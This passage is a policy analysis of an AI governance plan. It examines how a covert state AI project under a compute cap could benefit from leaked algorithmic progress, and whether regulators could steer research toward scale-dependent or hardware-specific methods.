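$$m(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

The gain grows with C because the exponent is positive. If β were 1.2 times α (an illustrative value), a declared project with 66 times the covert project's compute would gain 2.3 times as much from the method. If the covert project gained sevenfold, the declared project would gain about 16-fold. The leaked share would be only 70%, even though the covert project had learned the whole method, and the declared project's lead in effective compute would rise from 66-fold to about 150-fold.

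One reader of the plan claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If scale-dependent advances gave a covert project nothing, the leaked share could never exceed 10%, and reaching the cap would take 38 years. That is far too optimistic for the kind of project the plan needs to address. A hobbyist or a small country may be unable to use a method that works only on 100,000 chips, but a state with half a million hidden H100s could. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so half a million running at 40% of that speed could repeat DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10²⁴ operations in under six hours.

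An advance that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. The transformer's inventors trained their original model on eight chips in 2017. Other results need large training runs to discover but are easy to share, such as the finding that a promising idea stops working above a certain size. A covert project could not run many such experiments, so total research transparency would tell it about failures it could not have discovered itself.

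### Steering research towards methods that spread badly

The AI Futures Project wants to let models improve mainly through more compute. It also wants regulators to steer the remaining algorithmic research towards kinds that are hard to pass on: huge libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software designed for particular chips, and methods that depend on scale.

Growth from compute is preferable because it helps a covert project less than growth from algorithms. Declared labs' effective compute would still grow 15-fold a year if chips contributed 12-fold instead of fivefold and algorithms only 1.25-fold instead of threefold. The labs would notice little difference except higher costs. But with complete leakage, the covert project's algorithms would improve 1.25-fold a year instead of threefold, and it would need about 19 years instead of 3.8 to reach the level that the declared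 labs had on the day of the agreement.

Each of the three kinds has its own weakness. A library of practice tasks takes a lot of work to build, because each task needs an automatic way to check the answer, and under Plan A some of the library would stay in the sealed store. But a covert project that learned which kinds of task had helped could write its own, probably with an AI's help. Designs fitted to particular chips are safest when the chips are new, because factories would send new chips only to inspected sites, but a method tuned for the H100 would work just as well on a smuggled H100. Methods that depend on scale would help a large hidden project less than they help the declared labs, but would still help it somewhat.

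Companies might themselves steer some research away from algorithms that others could use. A commenter on the launch pointed out that if labs had to publish everything, they would either invest less in research or choose research useful only to someone with their private data or hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that the group wants this effect. He added that some algorithmic progress will happen regardless, because researchers probably can't learn how to make AI safe without also learning how to make it better.

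Regulators would still have to judge an idea before anyone knew how important it was. A panel reviewing the transformer in 2017 would have seen a translation system and could not have known that the design would matter most at a scale nobody had yet tried.

Relying on compute creates a different danger. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could accelerate its own development, calls the extra data centres "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly turn them over to the research it had held back, and the race would restart with far more hardware than before. Limiting compute and letting algorithms improve might reduce this danger, and would also make the rules easier to enforce. But it would give a covert project more algorithmic progress to copy and shrink the declared stock of chips that keeps it behind.

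Neither approach protects against a very large advance. Someone in the discussion of the plan noted that a human brain may do about as many operations a second as one H100, though estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously. If so, a covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the group's median estimate before accounting for detection, would have the computing power of more than a million brains and would lack only a learning method as efficient as the brain's. The group replied that this kind of risk is why the plan holds algorithms back. Under a frozen cap, the covert project's whole disadvantage is a factor of 66, so a single published method that made training 66 times as efficient at the project's scale would eliminate it.
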